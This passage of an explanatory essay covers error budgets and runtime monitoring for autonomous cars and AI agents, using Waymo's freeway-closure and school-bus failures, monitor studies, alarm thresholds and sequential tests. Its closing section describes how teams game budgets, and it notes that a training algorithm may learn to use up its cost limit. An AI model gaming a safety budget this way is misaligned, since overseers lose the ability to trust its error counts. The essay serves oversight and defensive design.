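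The crash statistics could not have revealed this problem. Waymo says the Route 101 events involved no injuries or collisions, so they do not count as crashes. At least until early 2026, Waymo also compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, which have no freeway closures. Breaking down the average by crash type can reveal some failures. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues distinguish eleven types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, but none of them covers a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything.

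NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes an equally specific failure, in which cars stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. This breaks an "until" rule, which temporal logic can express. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another specific failure, in which a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

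Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, whereas the California regulator described the entries into construction zones as recurring. The relevant rate for a rule about closures is the share of freeway closures that the cars entered, which Waymo's published crash figures do not include. The entries are extremely rare per mile driven, but most miles contain no closure. The seven entries on 18 May were not independent failures, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place.

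Testing a repair also requires counting closures. Suppose the old software entered one closure in 100. Even if the update changed nothing, a fleet would have a 37% chance of avoiding 100 closures in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 1%, the new software has to avoid 299 in a row, and those closures should differ in layout, lighting and signs. California has asked for proof that Waymo's cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Specifying a number of closures would make it possible to check whether the cars handle them "reliably".

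### Counting errors nobody has noticed yet

Once a system is in use, the sliding counter described earlier can track its budget, but only for errors that somebody or something has identified. Some errors become apparent within seconds. If a detector first finds a pedestrian 20 metres away, the car can work out where the pedestrian must have been in the preceding frames and count the misses. It can't do this for a pedestrian it never detects. Other errors may take much longer to surface. For example, a company may not learn for weeks that its agent has emailed a customer's data to a stranger.

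Operators should date each error by when it happened, not when somebody found it, and correct recent counts for errors not yet found. If reviewers normally find 60% of errors within a week, six known errors from last week suggest that there were about ten.

Substitute signals are available sooner. A monitor can look for gaps in a track, disagreement between sensors, and images unlike the training data. But in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. They recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it detects. A network's confidence isn't a reliable signal either, because the network can be confident and wrong.

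Salvi and colleagues built a monitor that uses information such as the weather, time of day, road type and image contrast to learn the conditions in which a detector makes mistakes. Its rules are readable, so an engineer can see, for example, that it treats the detector as reliable on a city street in clear daylight. It can also continue learning after developers retrain the detector, which matters because retraining may change the conditions in which errors occur.

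Operators have to review some unflagged encounters to find out how many errors a signal misses. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 encounters a week and the signal flags 500, of which 200 contain errors. Reviewers also check a random 1,000 of the 99,500 unflagged encounters and find two errors. This suggests about 200 errors among the unflagged encounters, so the signal catches roughly half of all errors. But because the sample contains only two errors, the number missed could be anywhere between about 24 and 720.

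### Forecasting a violation

A counter reports errors after they happen, but a forecast might leave time to prevent a violation. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, tested forecasting on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline while taxiing. The safety metric is the aircraft's distance from the centreline minus the 5-metre limit, so a value of zero or more is a violation.

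A second neural network received the recent values of the metric, the outputs of the first network and a description of the conditions, such as cloud cover. It predicted a probability distribution for the metric over the next three seconds, which the researchers took as the minimum time a human needs to take over. The monitor can then warn at any chosen probability of a violation. For a second and less often violated requirement, a limit on the aircraft's heading error, the best of four models gave these results:

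| Warn if the estimated chance of a violation is at least | Violations predicted | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 80% |
| 5% | 82% | 52% |
| 2.5% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 93% | 31% |

At the most cautious setting, more than two-thirds of warnings were false, and the monitor still missed 7% of violations. The distance requirement was much easier to monitor, and the cautious setting caught practically every violation, with 92% of its warnings correct. Forecasting 12 seconds ahead instead of three generally made the predictions worse.

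These percentages count individual time steps, so a monitor can score well by predicting that an aircraft already off course will still be off course a second later. Treating each violation as a single event and recording how early the first warning came would better show whether a pilot could have intervened. The method also requires measuring the metric's true value during operation. GPS can measure the distance from a centreline, but there is no comparable way to measure the distance to a pedestrian whom every sensor has missed.

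More recent monitors use other information. Salvi and colleagues' monitor can warn as soon as conditions become unfavourable, before any error occurs. ProbGuard uses the states an agent has passed through to estimate the chance that it will stay safe.

### Setting an alarm

An operator who checks the count every day needs a threshold that rarely raises a false alarm but still detects a real change quickly. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, normally makes one minor procedural slip a day, and has a budget of 45 slips in any 30 days. The following table shows what happens if the operator raises an alarm whenever a day's count reaches a threshold, assuming that slips are independent and are discovered the day they happen.

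| Slips in one day that trigger the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if slips rise to 5 a day | Average delay if slips rise to 2 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 days | 1.1 days | 3 days |
| 4 | 53 days | 1.4 days | 7 days |
| 5 | 9 months | 1.8 days | 19 days |
| 6 | 4.6 years | 2.6 days | 60 days |
| 7 | 33 years | 4.2 days | 221 days |

If an agent that was using 30 of its 45 slips starts making five a day, it exceeds the budget after about four days. A threshold of 6 will usually detect the change in time. At two slips a day, the agent exceeds the budget after about 16 days, but the same threshold takes 60 days to detect the change.

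Adding a weekly alarm to detect gradual deterioration solves this problem, while the daily alarm still detects sudden failures. If the operator also raises an alarm whenever a week's total reaches 14, they will detect a doubling after 13 days on average, with a false alarm every year and a half. The two alarms together produce about one false alarm a year.

Slow review and clustered slips both change these figures. If reviewers take a week to find each slip, every delay in the table grows by seven days, which adds 35 slips at five a day. If slips come in groups of five, perhaps because one confusing request triggers the whole group, a threshold of 5 raises a false alarm every five or six days instead of every nine months. In that case, it is better to count affected tasks or separate causes.

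### Checking every day

An ordinary statistical test is valid for one look at the data. If a team tests new data every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. A sequential test avoids this by accumulating evidence in a way that stays valid however often the team looks.

For the agent in the example, the test compares a rate of two slips a day with the normal rate of one. The score starts at 1, and after a day with k slips the operator multiplies it by

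2ᵏ / e

where e is about 2.72. A day without slips therefore reduces the score to 37% of its previous value, while a day with three slips almost triples it. If the true rate is no more than one a day, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the operator checks it every day for decades. This follows from an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939.

If the rate is two a day from the beginning, the score typically reaches 20 after about eight days. But after a month at one a day, the score has fallen so far that detecting a doubling takes about another month. Many monitoring schemes therefore set the score back to 1 whenever it drops below 1. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually occur. With a threshold of 1,000, the average time between false alarms is at least 1,000 days, and detecting a doubling takes about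 two and a half weeks.

Repeating a test before release makes a system more likely to pass by luck. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a zero-failure test. If the developers repeat the test ten times and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 40%.

### When the budget runs low

A response has to begin early enough to take effect before the system exceeds its error limit. If the system may make up to m errors in a window, and up to r more could occur before the response takes effect, the response should start at m − r errors. For example, the sign detector may miss a sign in up to 6 of 12 images. If a map shows that a sign is ahead and switching to a safer mode takes 0.3 seconds, or three images, the switch should begin at the third miss.

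An early response has to be mild because it will often be unnecessary. If the miss rate is 10% and misses are independent, about one window in nine will contain at least three misses. It would be reasonable to ask the pilot to look for the sign that often, but not to trigger emergency braking. For the agent, a weekly alarm could trigger an investigation, and a daily alarm could lead to the relevant permission being withdrawn until somebody has found the cause. If the agent exceeds the budget, it should stop doing that type of task.

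The response should cover every system that runs the same software, unless there is evidence that the cause is local. Waymo's first restriction applied only to Phoenix, and the largest group of entries followed a month later in California. In November, the company suspended freeway rides everywhere, although California's order did not require it to.

An operator should not resume normal service just because the error count has fallen. Errors drop out of a 30-day window after 30 days whether or not anyone has repaired the fault, so a fleet that stays off the freeway for that long will have a count of zero errors at freeway closures. Counting errors over the last 300 closures instead of the last 30 days avoids this, because old errors leave the window only when the cars encounter more closures.

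### How people get around a budget

A team under pressure can meet its error budget by changing what counts as an error. It might decide after a bad result that a half-hidden pedestrian was not really detectable, or that the weather was outside the approved conditions. Some such changes are justified, but the team should then apply the new definition to the old data as well and publish both results, so that others can see how much of the improvement comes from the definition. A team can also meet its budget by reviewing fewer encounters. If it reviews half as many, it will find about half as many errors, so it should report errors per reviewed encounter.

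Resetting the window has a similar effect. If the limit is five violations a quarter and the count restarts with each software release, a team that releases every two weeks could accumulate more than 30 violations in a quarter without exceeding the limit. The count should carry over to a new release unless the team can show that the release removed the cause of the earlier violations. An agent's count should also carry over between sessions and between copies of the agent.

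Some people will deliberately spend what remains of a safety budget, as teams running web services do with their error budgets, and a training algorithm with a cost limit may learn to use up its limit too. Setting the limit for training and daily operation well below the safety limit gives some protection, as does investigating any steady rise in errors, even if the total stays within the budget. A planned violation should count as a breach even if it is the first of the month, because the budget covers only accidental errors.
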